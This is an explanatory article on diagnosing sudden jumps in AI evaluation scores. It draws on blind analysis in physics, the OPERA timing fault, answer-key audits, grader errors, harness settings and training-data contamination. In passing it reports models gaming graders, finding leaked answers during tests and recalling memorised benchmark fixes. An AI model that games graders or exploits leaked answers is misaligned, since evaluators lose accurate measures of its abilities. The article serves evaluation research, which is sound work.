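The historical evidence that physicists have biased their results is disputed too. Four measurements of the speed of light from the 1930s agreed with one another but were about 17 kilometres per second off. Klein and Roodman also compared decades of measurements of four particle properties with earlier published averages. The measurements were closer to those averages than to the modern values, as one would expect if physicists had stopped looking for errors once their results matched earlier ones. Klein and Roodman admit that the effect "is not striking", that they selected the examples,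 and that several teams using the same flawed technique would produce the same pattern.

Better evidence comes from a case where physicists worked both with and without blinding. In the early 1980s, William Fairbank's group reported electric charges one third the size of an electron's, which in theory should never appear alone. Luis Alvarez suggested repeating the work with secret random numbers added to the charges. When the group did this with new data, the fractional charges did not appear. This is only one case, but preventing the bias is still worthwhile because, as Klein and Roodman point out, nobody can measure its size and correct for it later.

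Chekanov describes approaches that range from strict blinding to almost none, and notes that published papers often don't make clear how strict their blinding was. A team can avoid this ambiguity by reporting exactly what it hid, from whom and until when.

Some physicists argue that independent teams make blinding unnecessary. Oser replies that if the first team is wrong, the second may stop looking for errors as soon as it gets the same answer.

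### What evaluators already do

Some evaluators already register their plans before testing. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) fixed its method and its rules for excluding models on March 25, 2026, then tested six models released after that date. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes testing how well people understand a model by having them predict eval results before the evals are run.

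Some evaluations hide which model produced an answer. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on real scientific requests, uses three AI models as judges. It replaces the names of the tested models with codes and withholds the cost of each run, which would reveal the vendor. Such masking can change results substantially. In *Question Answering on Patient Medical Records with Private Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025), the older model GPT-4o compared its own answers with another model's. It showed little bias toward itself when it was not told whose answers were whose, but the win rate changed by 13 points when it was told.

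*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) describes three blind comparisons of AI models, covering 1,885 pairs of outputs. The researchers registered each comparison beforehand and did not look at any results until all the votes were in. They also checked that the rater did not favour one side of the screen and made the same choice when shown the same pair again.

CASP, a long-running contest to predict protein shapes, shows how blind testing can help interpret a sudden AI advance. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) names blind testing and independent assessors as the contest's core components. Accuracy rose sharply in 2020, and *High Accuracy Assessment in CASP14* (Lupas, Pereira and Hartmann, 2020) attributed this mostly to one group, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold team. Leaked answers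 were an unlikely explanation because the contest used structures that entrants had not seen.

AI industry guidance includes a partial step toward blind analysis. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it, to increase objectivity.

### A blind protocol for evals

The protocol below combines these practices with the physicists' methods. Its secret constants, planted checkpoints and rule of equal scrutiny are proposals. The protocol needs a custodian from outside the training team, who keeps the secrets, and analysts who don't know them.

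1. The analysts file their predictions and rules before the run. They record the change they expect on each benchmark, the harness settings, the checks they will make and the grounds for excluding a task. An exclusion rule should depend on what went wrong and never on the score. For example, the team might drop a task for every checkpoint if the harness crashed before the model received it.

2. The custodian gives each checkpoint a random label and removes names, dates, costs and response times from the material that the analysts see.

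3. The custodian adds a secret constant to each checkpoint's score. Each checkpoint needs its own constant, because a shared one would leave the gaps between checkpoints visible. Analysts can still see that a fix moved a score by three points, or that two runs of one checkpoint agree. KTeV's secret sign would be less useful here. Correcting a grader that has rejected good answers can only raise a score, so the first such fix would reveal the sign.

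4. The custodian plants checkpoints whose true status is known. One is an unchanged copy of the old checkpoint under a second label, which tests whether the team reports gains that aren't there. Another is a copy that the custodian has deliberately trained on some of the test answers, which tests whether the team notices contamination. Somebody else should check the plants, given LIGO's experience, and the lab should delete the contaminated copy afterward.

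5. The analysts give every checkpoint the same scrutiny, whether its score has risen or fallen. They read equal numbers of transcripts (records of what the model wrote and did), and they apply any fix to all the checkpoints.

6. The analysts freeze the scores, and the custodian unblinds them in two stages. The custodian first removes the constants and says which entry is the baseline. The analysts write down what they think caused each change, and only then does the custodian reveal what the other entries were.

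### A worked example

Suppose a lab tests a new checkpoint on a 200-question benchmark, and the analysts predict it will score 0 to 8 points higher than the old one. The custodian includes both checkpoints in the test, along with an unchanged copy of the old checkpoint and another copy trained on the answers to 40 of the questions. All four models also answer 200 new questions of similar difficulty, and the custodian keeps those scores hidden.

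The grader rejects some correct answers because of their formatting. To find these, the analysts reread every rejected answer. The custodian shuffles the answers from all four entries together and removes the labels, so the analysts can't work out any entry's score by counting its rejected answers.

| Entry | What it is | Score before audit | Score after audit | Secret constant | What analysts see after audit | Score on fresh questions |
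|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | Old checkpoint | 40% | 45% | +31 | 76 | 44% |
| X | New checkpoint | 55% | 58% | −62 | −4 | 56% |
| Y | Old checkpoint, unchanged copy | 41.5% | 46% | −12 | 34 | 44.5% |
| Z | Old checkpoint trained on 40 answers | 52% | 56% | +27 | 83 | 44.5% |

The audit reduced the new checkpoint's gain from 15 points to 13. Without blinding, the result could have depended on what the team wanted, even with every correction valid. A team hoping for a large gain might have reread only the new checkpoint's rejected answers, which would have raised the gain to 18 points. A team that didn't believe the gain might have reread only the old checkpoint's rejected answers, which would have cut it to 10.

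After the analysts freeze the scores, the custodian removes the constants and names W as the baseline. X gained 13 points, Y gained 1 and Z gained 11. If X improved on 38 questions and got worse on 12, its gain is about 3.8 standard errors. If Z improved on 30 and got worse on 8, its gain is about 3.7. Chance alone would very rarely produce gains this large, but on the fresh questions X's gain is still 12 points and Z's is only half a point.

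The analysts write down that Y has not changed and that Z has probably seen the answers. They also write that X's gain is larger than they predicted and is not explained by chance, the grader fault or leaked answers. This test can't show whether X has a new ability or just responds better to the lab's prompts and tools. The custodian then reveals the identities. The team was right about both plants, Y and Z, which makes its conclusion about X somewhat more credible. If it had called Z's gain real, the lab should have distrusted the conclusion about X as well.

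Two planted checkpoints are too few to show how reliably a team detects contamination. Even a team that caught 20 out of 20 contaminated checkpoints could have a true miss rate as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The lab should therefore record the team's results over many rounds.

### Where blinding fails

The protocol's biggest weakness is that people investigate jumps by reading transcripts. Klein and Roodman warn that none of the methods they describe works when people select signals by inspecting events one at a time. A model's writing style can identify it, and the transcript of a coding task may show whether the tests passed. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) removes stylistic markers only "where possible". A lab can have one group read transcripts and propose general rules, and another group that hasn't read them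 decide whether to adopt the rules, but it should describe the result as partly blind.

Analysts could also look up the score in eval logs or dashboards. The custodian can restrict access to these and record who opens them, but the protocol still depends on people's honesty. The same is true of LIGO's blind injections. According to a LIGO technical note, they are "only blind by convention", because any member willing to break the rules could find traces of them.

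Often someone will have noticed the jump before anyone thought of blinding. The lab can't hide that score again, but it can blind the follow-up by recording predictions for a fresh set of questions or a second harness, then hiding those results until the analysts have finished their checks.

Blinding is most dangerous when the test measures a harmful ability. A secret constant could make an alarming score look ordinary for days while staff continue to use the model. Medical researchers similarly worried that a blinded team might fail to step in when a trial was harming patients. The psychologist Robert MacCoun told Stanford News that the solution is to have a separate monitoring team see the real data while the analysts remain blind.

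A lab should likewise name one person who immediately sees every real score on dangerous skills and has the authority to act on it. That person must also know which checkpoints were planted as tests. Otherwise the lab might halt a release because of a planted checkpoint, or dismiss a real warning as another test.

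## Faults in the measurement

A systematic error pushes every repetition of a measurement the same way, and neither more data nor a blind analysis protects against it. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. They had a six-sigma result, a blind analysis and months of checks, but the main cause of the result was a loose cable.

### The OPERA result

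OPERA was a detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory, beneath a mountain in Italy. It recorded neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, from a beam produced about 730 km away at CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva. Physicists built OPERA to study how neutrinos change from one type to another, but they could also use it to measure the neutrinos' speed. In theory, that speed should have differed from the speed of light by less than one part in 10¹⁹.

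Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* that neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have, on a journey of about 2.4 milliseconds. The random error was 6.9 nanoseconds, and the team estimated the systematic error at 7.4 nanoseconds. The combined error was about 10 nanoseconds, which made the result 6.0 sigma.

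CERN made the neutrinos from pulses of protons that lasted 10,500 nanoseconds, and nobody could tell which moment in a pulse had produced a given neutrino. So the team compared the shape of the pulses with the distribution of 16,111 arrival times and found the time shift that best aligned the two. Both ends of the beam had identical GPS receivers and atomic clocks. The Swiss metrology institute calibrated this equipment, and its German counterpart checked the link between the two ends with a portable device. Surveyors measured the distance to within 20 cm. The analysts hid the answer from themselves by using outdated values for the equipment's delays until the final step.

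After about six months of checks, the team presented the result on September 23, 2011. It called the early arrival an anomaly, declined to interpret it, and said it would keep looking for unknown systematic effects. CERN invited other physicists to scrutinise the work and, ideally, repeat it. Many physicists were sceptical. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had arrived so close in time to its light that their speeds could differ by at most two parts per billion, about 12,000 times less than the difference OPERA reported. Those neutrinos had much lower energies, however. Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that faster-than-light neutrinos would lose energy on the way, but OPERA's neutrinos had not.

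Some critics suspected that the error came from matching pulse shapes. In October and November CERN sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long, 524 nanoseconds apart, so the team could match each neutrino to its pulse. Twenty neutrinos arrived 62.1 nanoseconds early on average. A reanalysis of the main data gave an early arrival of 57.8 nanoseconds, with a significance of 6.2 sigma.

### The loose connector and the fast clock

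The GPS receiver was above ground, and its time signal reached the detector through 8.3 km of optical fibre. OPERA's staff measured the fibre's delay as 40,996 nanoseconds in 2006 and confirmed it with a portable atomic clock in 2007. They put the uncertainty at 1 nanosecond. OPERA collected the neutrino data from 2009 to 2011.

In December 2011, during the beam's winter shutdown, staff remeasured the fibre's delay and found it 73 nanoseconds longer than before. By mid-February they had traced the change to a connector that was not fully screwed in. Less light got through, so the electronics at the far end took longer to register each pulse. The underground clock therefore ran late, which made the neutrinos seem to arrive early.

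The staff also found that the underground clock ran too fast, by 0.124 parts per million. It gained about 74 nanoseconds in each 0.6-second cycle before resetting. This made neutrinos seem late, which hid part of the first fault's effect. If the team had corrected only the connector, the neutrinos would have seemed to arrive about 15 nanoseconds later than light would. With both corrections, their measured arrival was 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a random error of 7.4 nanoseconds and a systematic error of about 8, which is consistent with the speed of light.

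Other detectors at Gran Sasso supplied independent evidence. Particles from cosmic rays sometimes crossed both OPERA and a neighbouring detector called LVD. When physicists compared the times the two recorded, they found that OPERA's clock had shifted between 2008 and 2011 by an amount that matched the anomaly. In March 2012, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector at the CNGS beam* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reported that seven neutrinos from CERN's short pulses, timed by a third experiment, ICARUS, had travelled at the speed of light. In June, after a new run, OPERA and three other Gran Sasso experiments reported speeds consistent with that of light.

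OPERA's spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, and its physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, resigned on March 30, 2012, although a vote of no confidence among the collaboration's group leaders had failed. Ereditato defended the team's rigour and complained that others had "excessively sensationalized" the result.

### Why repetition did not expose the fault

Each of OPERA's measurements was the sum of the true time, a fixed error and a random error. Averaging N measurements divides the random error by √N but does not change the fixed error, so more data made the team more confident in a wrong number. The short pulses ruled out a mistake in the pulse shapes, but the time signal still came through the loose connector. ICARUS's seven neutrinos were more informative than OPERA's thousands because their timing did not depend on that connector.

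The six-sigma figure included an allowance for systematic error, but only for faults that the team had thought of. They allowed 1 nanosecond of error for a fibre that was off by 73 nanoseconds. The fibre's calibration was accurate when it was first done but had since gone out of date.

A lab that reruns a surprising eval with the same harness, grader and answer key can repeat the original error, as OPERA did in November 2011 when it remeasured the speed of neutrinos with the same faulty timing equipment. A better check shares as few parts as possible with the original. For example, it could use a harness that another team wrote or an answer key that somebody worked out afresh. The lab should also retest its equipment after a jump, even if the equipment passed when it was first installed.

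### Wrong answer keys and the FrontierMath audit

An answer key lists the answers that the grader accepts. If an entry is wrong, the grader rejects the correct answer every time. FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI runs and OpenAI funded, had many wrong entries in its answer key. Most of its problems are unpublished, and many would take a specialist hours or days. Tiers 1 to 3 form the base set, and Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

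Epoch AI originally commissioned second reviews of a random sample of FrontierMath problems and found errors in about 1 in 20. On May 11, 2026, it reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the time the corrected version came out on June 12, the share had risen to 42%. The counts in the table come from the changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page.

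| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems before the audit | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems after the audit | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

The second reviewers probably missed so much because checking an answer properly requires solving the problem. Even the public examples got little scrutiny. One contained a nonsensical formula for about four months before a reader reported it.

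Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed similar. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro originally scored 38% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On Tiers 1 to 3, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI held and 42% of the others, or roughly 50% overall. After the correction, it scored 58.5% on Tier 4 and 82.5% on Tiers 1 to 3, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko that tracks benchmark scores.

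A simple calculation explains most of this. Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of the problems, and the answer key is wrong for a share *e*, regardless of difficulty. The model gets no credit for correct solutions to problems with a wrong key, so it scores *a*(1 − *e*). Correcting the key raises the score by *a* × *e*, to *a*, although the model has not changed. For GPT-5.4 Pro on Tiers 1 to 3, this predicts an original score of 0.825 × 0.57, or 47%, close to the actual figure.

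Correcting an answer key raises scores more for stronger models. If 43% of the key is wrong, a model that can solve 10% of the problems gains about 4 points from the correction, and one that can solve 90% gains about 39. This widens the gaps between models, which can look like faster progress. Comparing scores from different versions of the test exaggerates the gaps further. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, which is 50 points above GPT-5.4 Pro's score on the original version but only about 30 above its score on the corrected one.

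Luck or a change in the test settings probably contributed, along with the correction, to GPT-5.5's gain between the two versions. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the model rose from about 35% to 72.5% on Tier 4 and attributes this mostly to the corrected problems. The first score is 17 of the 48 private problems, and the second is about 30 of the 41 that remained. Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in that tier, so the model would have had to solve essentially all of them for the correction to explain the gain.

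The faulty key also hid real ability. With 43% of Tiers 1 to 3 affected, even a perfect mathematician would have scored about 57%. If a test of a dangerous skill had a key that bad, no model could have crossed a capability threshold of 60%. The corrected version does not have this ceiling. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* leaderboard lists a score of 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol, from a run that Epoch AI started on September 29, 2026.

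### Ambiguous tasks and mistaken graders

Even when the answer key is correct, a task may be impossible to answer or the grader may misjudge the answer. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) looked for both problems in Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level math problems. A mathematician read every problem twice. The team edited 647 of them, tagged 247 as unsuitable for ordinary grading, and called the revised set Omni-MATH-2.

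Some of the tagged problems referred to a missing picture. When one asked for the perimeter of "the figure shown", GPT-5 replied that it needed the figure, and the grader marked the reply wrong. Other problems asked for a proof, but the answer key contained only a short final answer. Still others asked for an estimate and awarded points for closeness. One of GPT-5's estimates deserved 18.44 points out of 20 but got no credit.

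The team then set the tagged problems aside and tested five models on the other 4,181. Two AI graders marked the same answers: Omni-Judge, which came with the original benchmark, and GPT-5 mini. The ranking changed with the grader, and Gemini 3 Pro came first only under GPT-5 mini. The graders differed most on the hardest problems, where Omni-Judge scored one model 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did and another about 4 points higher.

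Two mathematicians checked 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the graders disagreed. In 14 cases, the problem or its answer key was at fault. In the rest, the grader Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it marked equal expressions as different. In one case, it rejected a fraction that differed from the answer key only in how far it was simplified.

The two graders agreed on about 92% of GPT-5's answers, so the 96.4% figure isn't Omni-Judge's error rate across all answers, though both graders may have made the same mistakes on some of the answers they agreed on. GPT-5's total score was nearly the same under both graders, so Omni-Judge must have accepted many wrong answers as well as rejecting right ones. A lab that compared only the totals would have concluded that Omni-Judge was working.

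GPT-5 mini made grading mistakes too. One problem asked for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n², and the answer key listed four pairs. GPT-5 gave a general rule that also covers other valid pairs, such as 9 and 2 (17 divides 85). GPT-5 mini had been told to treat the key as correct, so it rejected the better answer.

### Limits, tools, formats and failed runs

In early 2025 OpenAI reported that o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting and with a Python tool, solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt. Epoch AI tested the same model at the same setting and got 11%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing time or a different selection of problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, later looked at the transcripts of the high-scoring run, which were extremely long and showed the model often catching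 its own errors and backtracking. Glazer was fairly sure that the public couldn't get this performance from the model.

A lab that tested one checkpoint with Epoch AI's method and the next with OpenAI's could have seen a 21-point jump even if the model had not improved.

Many settings can affect an evaluation result. On FrontierMath, for example, Epoch AI currently allows 1,000,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. Once it has used 660,000 tokens, the model must submit an answer. Each piece of code it runs has 30 seconds to finish. A higher limit might let a model complete a solution it would otherwise have abandoned.

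Access to tools can change what a problem tests. Epoch AI has allowed web search in some runs, because the problems are private and it considers looking up papers fair. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, but Epoch AI's preliminary analysis suggested that it had found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

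Prompt and answer formats also affect scores. FrontierMath requires the answer as a Python function that takes no inputs, prints nothing and contains no comments. A new model may score higher partly because it follows these instructions more reliably, which is a real improvement but not one in mathematics.

Labs also differ in how they count failed runs. Suppose a model solves 100 of 200 tasks and the harness crashes on 20 others. The score is 50% if the lab counts the crashes as failures, and 55.6% (100 out of 180) if it leaves them out. Leaving them out overstates the model's ability if crashes are more common on long, difficult tasks. FrontierMath gives zero for a missing answer, whatever the reason.

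### An ordered fault search

A lab can search for these faults in the following order, starting with the check that takes the least work.

1. **Compare the configurations.** List every difference between the two runs, including the versions of the harness, grader and answer key, the prompt, the tools, the limits and the treatment of failed runs. Then compare how many tasks each run scored, how many crashed and how many hit a limit. These counts can reveal a change that nobody recorded.

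2. **Swap the harnesses.** Run the old model on the new harness and the new model on the old one, and compare the results task by task. Totals can hide differences. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* post describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro in different harnesses that each solved six problems. Only four were the same.

3. **Read a random sample of passes and failures from both models.** Passes may show that a grader accepted a wrong answer or that the model exploited it, and failures may show that it rejected a right one. If 30 randomly chosen passes contain no fault, the lab can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of all passes do. This holds only if the readers can recognise a fault, so on hard tasks they need to work out the answer themselves.

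4. **Regrade with a second grader.** The lab can do this with stored answers, and should regrade the old model's as well as the new one's. Experts should settle the disagreements, as Ballon and colleagues' mathematicians did, and check some answers on which the graders agree. They should also check tasks where several strong models give the same answer and the key has a different one.

### Comparing two models on two harnesses

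Suppose the old model scored 40% on the old harness and the new model scores 55% on the new one. The 15-point jump could come from the model, the harness, or both. Running the old model on the new harness and the new model on the old harness can separate the two effects. The table shows three possible outcomes, with invented scores.

| | Old model, old harness | New model, old harness | Old model, new harness | New model, new harness | New model's gain on old harness | New model's gain on new harness |
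|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 40% | 43% | 52% | 55% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Case B | 40% | 54% | 41% | 55% | 14 points | 14 points |
| Case C | 40% | 42% | 41% | 55% | 2 points | 14 points |

In case A, the new harness raises either model's score by 12 points, and the new model scores only 3 points higher than the old one. The lab can change one part of the harness at a time to find the cause. Suppose the new harness has a different grader, leaves out crashed runs and allows more tokens. Regrading the old model's stored answers raises its score from 40% to 41%, and leaving out crashed runs raises it to 43%. Rerunning the old model with the higher token limit as well raises it to 52%, so the token limit accounts for 9 of the 12 points.

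The new harness may still be right, since the old limit may have been cutting off good solutions. In that case, the old model was more capable than the lab had believed. If the benchmark measures a dangerous skill and the old model is already public, the lab should reconsider that model's safeguards too.

In case B, nearly all of the gain comes from the new model. In case C, the new model does much better than the old one, but only on the new harness. It may be able to use tools that the old model could not, as happened with Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. Or the old harness may have a defect that affects only the new model, for example by cutting off its longer answers. The lab has to read the transcripts to find out which.

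Case C also needs more data than the others because it depends on the difference between the two gains, which is calculated from all four scores. Here that difference is 12 points. On 200 tasks, its standard error is about 7 points if the four runs are treated as independent, so the difference is only 1.7 standard errors from zero. The lab should compare results task by task and, if the difference is still unclear, run more tasks.

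Swapping harnesses can't reveal a fault that both share. If both use the same faulty answer key, for instance, a new model that has learned the key's mistakes would produce the pattern in case B. To catch this, somebody has to solve a sample of the tasks without looking at the key.

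## Contamination, leaked answers and gamed graders

A model can score well on a test without having the skill the test is meant to measure, even when the harness, grader and answer key all work as designed. The score is real, but it doesn't come from that skill. Similarly, the BICEP2 telescope picked up a real signal that its team took for a trace of the early universe, but the signal came largely from dust in our own galaxy.

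Three things can raise a model's score without making it more capable: contaminated training data, answers found during the test (on the internet or in a file left in the test environment), and grader gaming. CAISI, the centre within NIST that tests AI models, treats answers found during a test as a separate problem from contaminated training data. An agent with internet access can look up an answer even if the question was written after the model was trained, so clean training data doesn't prevent this.

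Looking up answers and gaming the grader usually leave traces in the transcript. But a model that remembers an answer from training may write out an ordinary solution, so the lab also has to search the training data or test what the model remembers.

### Searching the training data

The standard check for contamination is to search for runs of words that appear in both the training data and the test. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a typical version. The developers indexed the questions from 208 benchmarks and flagged any training document that shared eight consecutive words with a question. They then removed the matches for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. In the worst-affected dataset, 0.026% of documents matched. Matching shorter runs would catch more copies but also flag more documents that merely share a stock phrase.

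The search only finds contamination in the data it covers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of the 450 questions in a logic test overlapped with the training data because both came from the same pool. The developers had checked their other sources but assumed that this pool was only for testing. Removing the overlapping questions changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points, depending on the version of the model. Contamination with such uneven effects can easily create a jump between two checkpoints.

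A bigger weakness is that the search misses paraphrases and translations, as the K2-Horizon developers acknowledge. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much it misses by looking for "semantic duplicates", training examples that teach a model to solve a test question without sharing its wording. For instance, MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that turns a list containing other lists into a single plain list. The training data included a function that does the same job but has a different description, variable names and method.

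The team searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish everything they train on. A program converted each test question and training passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An AI judge examined the passages closest to each question and found semantic duplicates for every MBPP exercise and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The team then rebuilt several developers' filters and applied them to the duplicates.

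| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5's | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| Olmo 3's | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| GPT-3's (matching runs of 13 words) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4's (matching runs of 50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| All the filters tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The 76% figure depends heavily on the judge. In a check against human labels, the judge wrongly counted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs as duplicates. It examined up to 500 passages per problem, so even a much lower error rate could make a clean problem look contaminated. A stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs, which should have removed many of these mistakes. The figure could also be too low, because the judge missed 30% of one kind of partial duplicate and the team searched only 1% of the pretraining data.

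A model that has practised flattening lists may also have gained a real skill. To test whether such practice teaches anything broader, the team trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, which consists of reasoning puzzles told as stories, accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on both halves but did not rise on a related set of detective puzzles. This suggests that the model had learned to do MuSR rather than to reason better, though its accuracy on the detective puzzles was so close to chance that they might not have shown an improvement. Training on duplicates of MBPP questions also raised the score on a separate coding benchmark from 55% to 67%, which looks more like a real gain in skill. Counting duplicates therefore can't show how much of a score is undeserved.

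Developers can search training data for leaked benchmark material by meaning as well as wording. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a filter that shortlists similar texts, then uses an AI judge to separate leaked answers and methods from harmless similarities of style. It removed 20,671 training samples, about 0.09% of the post-training data. These samples matched 6% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks checked. The result depends on how the judge distinguishes leaked methods from ordinary lessons, and a strict filter may delete useful training material.

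### A contaminated score that rose without a jump

The developers of Soofi S, an open German and English model, accidentally trained it on paraphrased questions from GPQA, a science benchmark. They had meant to include only the training portions of 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training portion, but its entire test set carries the default label "train", and their software selected data by label.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) explains that the model's developers tracked benchmark scores during training and would have investigated a sudden jump on a single test. No such jump appeared. The GPQA-Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, and the score on a coding benchmark rose by 18.3 points. Outsiders found the problem this check had missed shortly after release by reading the published training data, which they couldn't have done with a closed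 model.

The developers withdrew the GPQA scores, audited the rest of the dataset, and found three more benchmarks with the same problem. They now check each dataset against its original publication, which addresses the cause. They also screen training data for matching runs of words, but that would probably have missed these questions because they were paraphrased and partly in German. A lab that investigates only jumps would have missed them too, so it should apply the same contamination checks to scores that rise as expected.

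### Testing what a model remembers

Some benchmark authors put a canary string, a unique line of random characters, in their files. Developers can then remove any document containing the string from their training data, and anyone can check whether a model reproduces it. If a model does, the files were almost certainly in its training data, though it may not have learned the answers. Failure to reproduce the string is only weak evidence that the model never saw the questions, because people often copy questions without the string, and paraphrased versions don't include it.

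A more direct check is to give a model a task's identifier, or a fragment of its text, and see whether it can supply the rest. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from public bug reports and their fixes. It reported the results, along with an audit of the tasks, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026).

The audit covered 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the benchmark, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

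- 35.5% had tests that insisted on details of the solution, such as a function name, that the task description didn't specify.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the description didn't request.
- 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined. The share in the whole benchmark is probably lower, since OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model had struggled with. But those 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, slightly above the best score at the time, 80.9%.

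GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", but the task description didn't make that clear. The model wrote in its reasoning that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, which was correct. Faulty tests can therefore make contamination worse, because a model can pass them by remembering details that programming skill can't supply.

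To test recall, OpenAI had GPT-5 question the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. One AI judge rated how much each model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. Given only the identifier of one task, Gemini 3 Flash produced the substance of the task's description and the exact fix.

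Some of the published examples are weaker evidence of contamination. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix that makes a login function stop early when there is no username, but its prompt already said that the function shouldn't query the database in that case, so a good programmer could have guessed much of the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment word for word, but the comment came from public code that the fix deleted, so the model may have been trained on the software's code and not on the benchmark. OpenAI didn't publish a count of the tasks each model had memorized, so the effect on scores is hard to estimate.

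A model that can't recall a task may still be contaminated, since Spiesberger and colleagues' models improved without seeing any test question verbatim. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* that longer solutions are exponentially harder to memorise. A few leaked answers are therefore a more plausible explanation for a jump on a multiple-choice test than for a jump on a test that requires long proofs.

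OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same recall test found fewer and milder cases of contamination on SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

### Reworded and new questions

A lab that can't search the training data can reword the test questions. If the model then does worse, it may have memorised the originals. But rewording can also make a question harder or introduce a mistake. And a model that learned the content of a question, rather than its wording, may keep its advantage.

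Labs can also compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cut-off, when its training data ends. A drop after the cut-off suggests that the model had seen the earlier material. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) showed that this signal depends on who writes the questions. In that study, an AI model wrote 1,643 multi-step problems based on mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months. Eight models did no worse on problems from papers published after their cut-offs, and their average score was 2.2 points higher.

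The team then blanked out words in the abstracts of such papers and asked models to fill them in. All six models did worse on papers from after their cut-offs, by 0.7 to 5.3 points. The team also tried LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark on which earlier researchers had found a clear drop after the cut-off. The drop disappeared when an AI model rewrote the problems so that the same solutions still worked.

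Rewriting may make the test fairer by stopping models from recognising the source text, or it may only hide the signs of contamination. Either way, a lab shouldn't treat a steady score on AI-written questions as proof that the training data was clean. A drop on fill-in-the-blank questions doesn't prove cheating either, because a model that has read more of the earlier papers will remember more of their wording.

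### An 18-point gap between old and new questions

Suppose a model scores 80% on 200 questions that have been public for two years. The lab then has experts write 200 new questions with the same topics, format and intended difficulty, and the model scores 62%. The 18-point gap has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

If memory explains the whole gap, the model must remember more of the test than one might expect. Let *m* be the share of old questions that it answers correctly from memory, and suppose it solves 62% of the rest:

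*m* + 0.62(1 − *m*) = 0.80

This gives *m* = 0.47. To account for the gap, the model would have to remember almost half of the old questions, because remembering an answer raises the score only on questions it would otherwise get wrong. If a search of the training data finds only 5% of the questions, memory of those could add at most about 2 points (0.05 × 0.38). The search may have missed paraphrases, or something else may be causing most of the gap.

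A model may score lower on new questions because they are harder. Experts who try out draft questions on current models tend to discard the ones the models answer correctly. Some new questions may depend on facts or software from after the training cut-off, which the model would not know about even if leaked answers had not inflated its old score. New questions have also been checked less, so more of them may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key.

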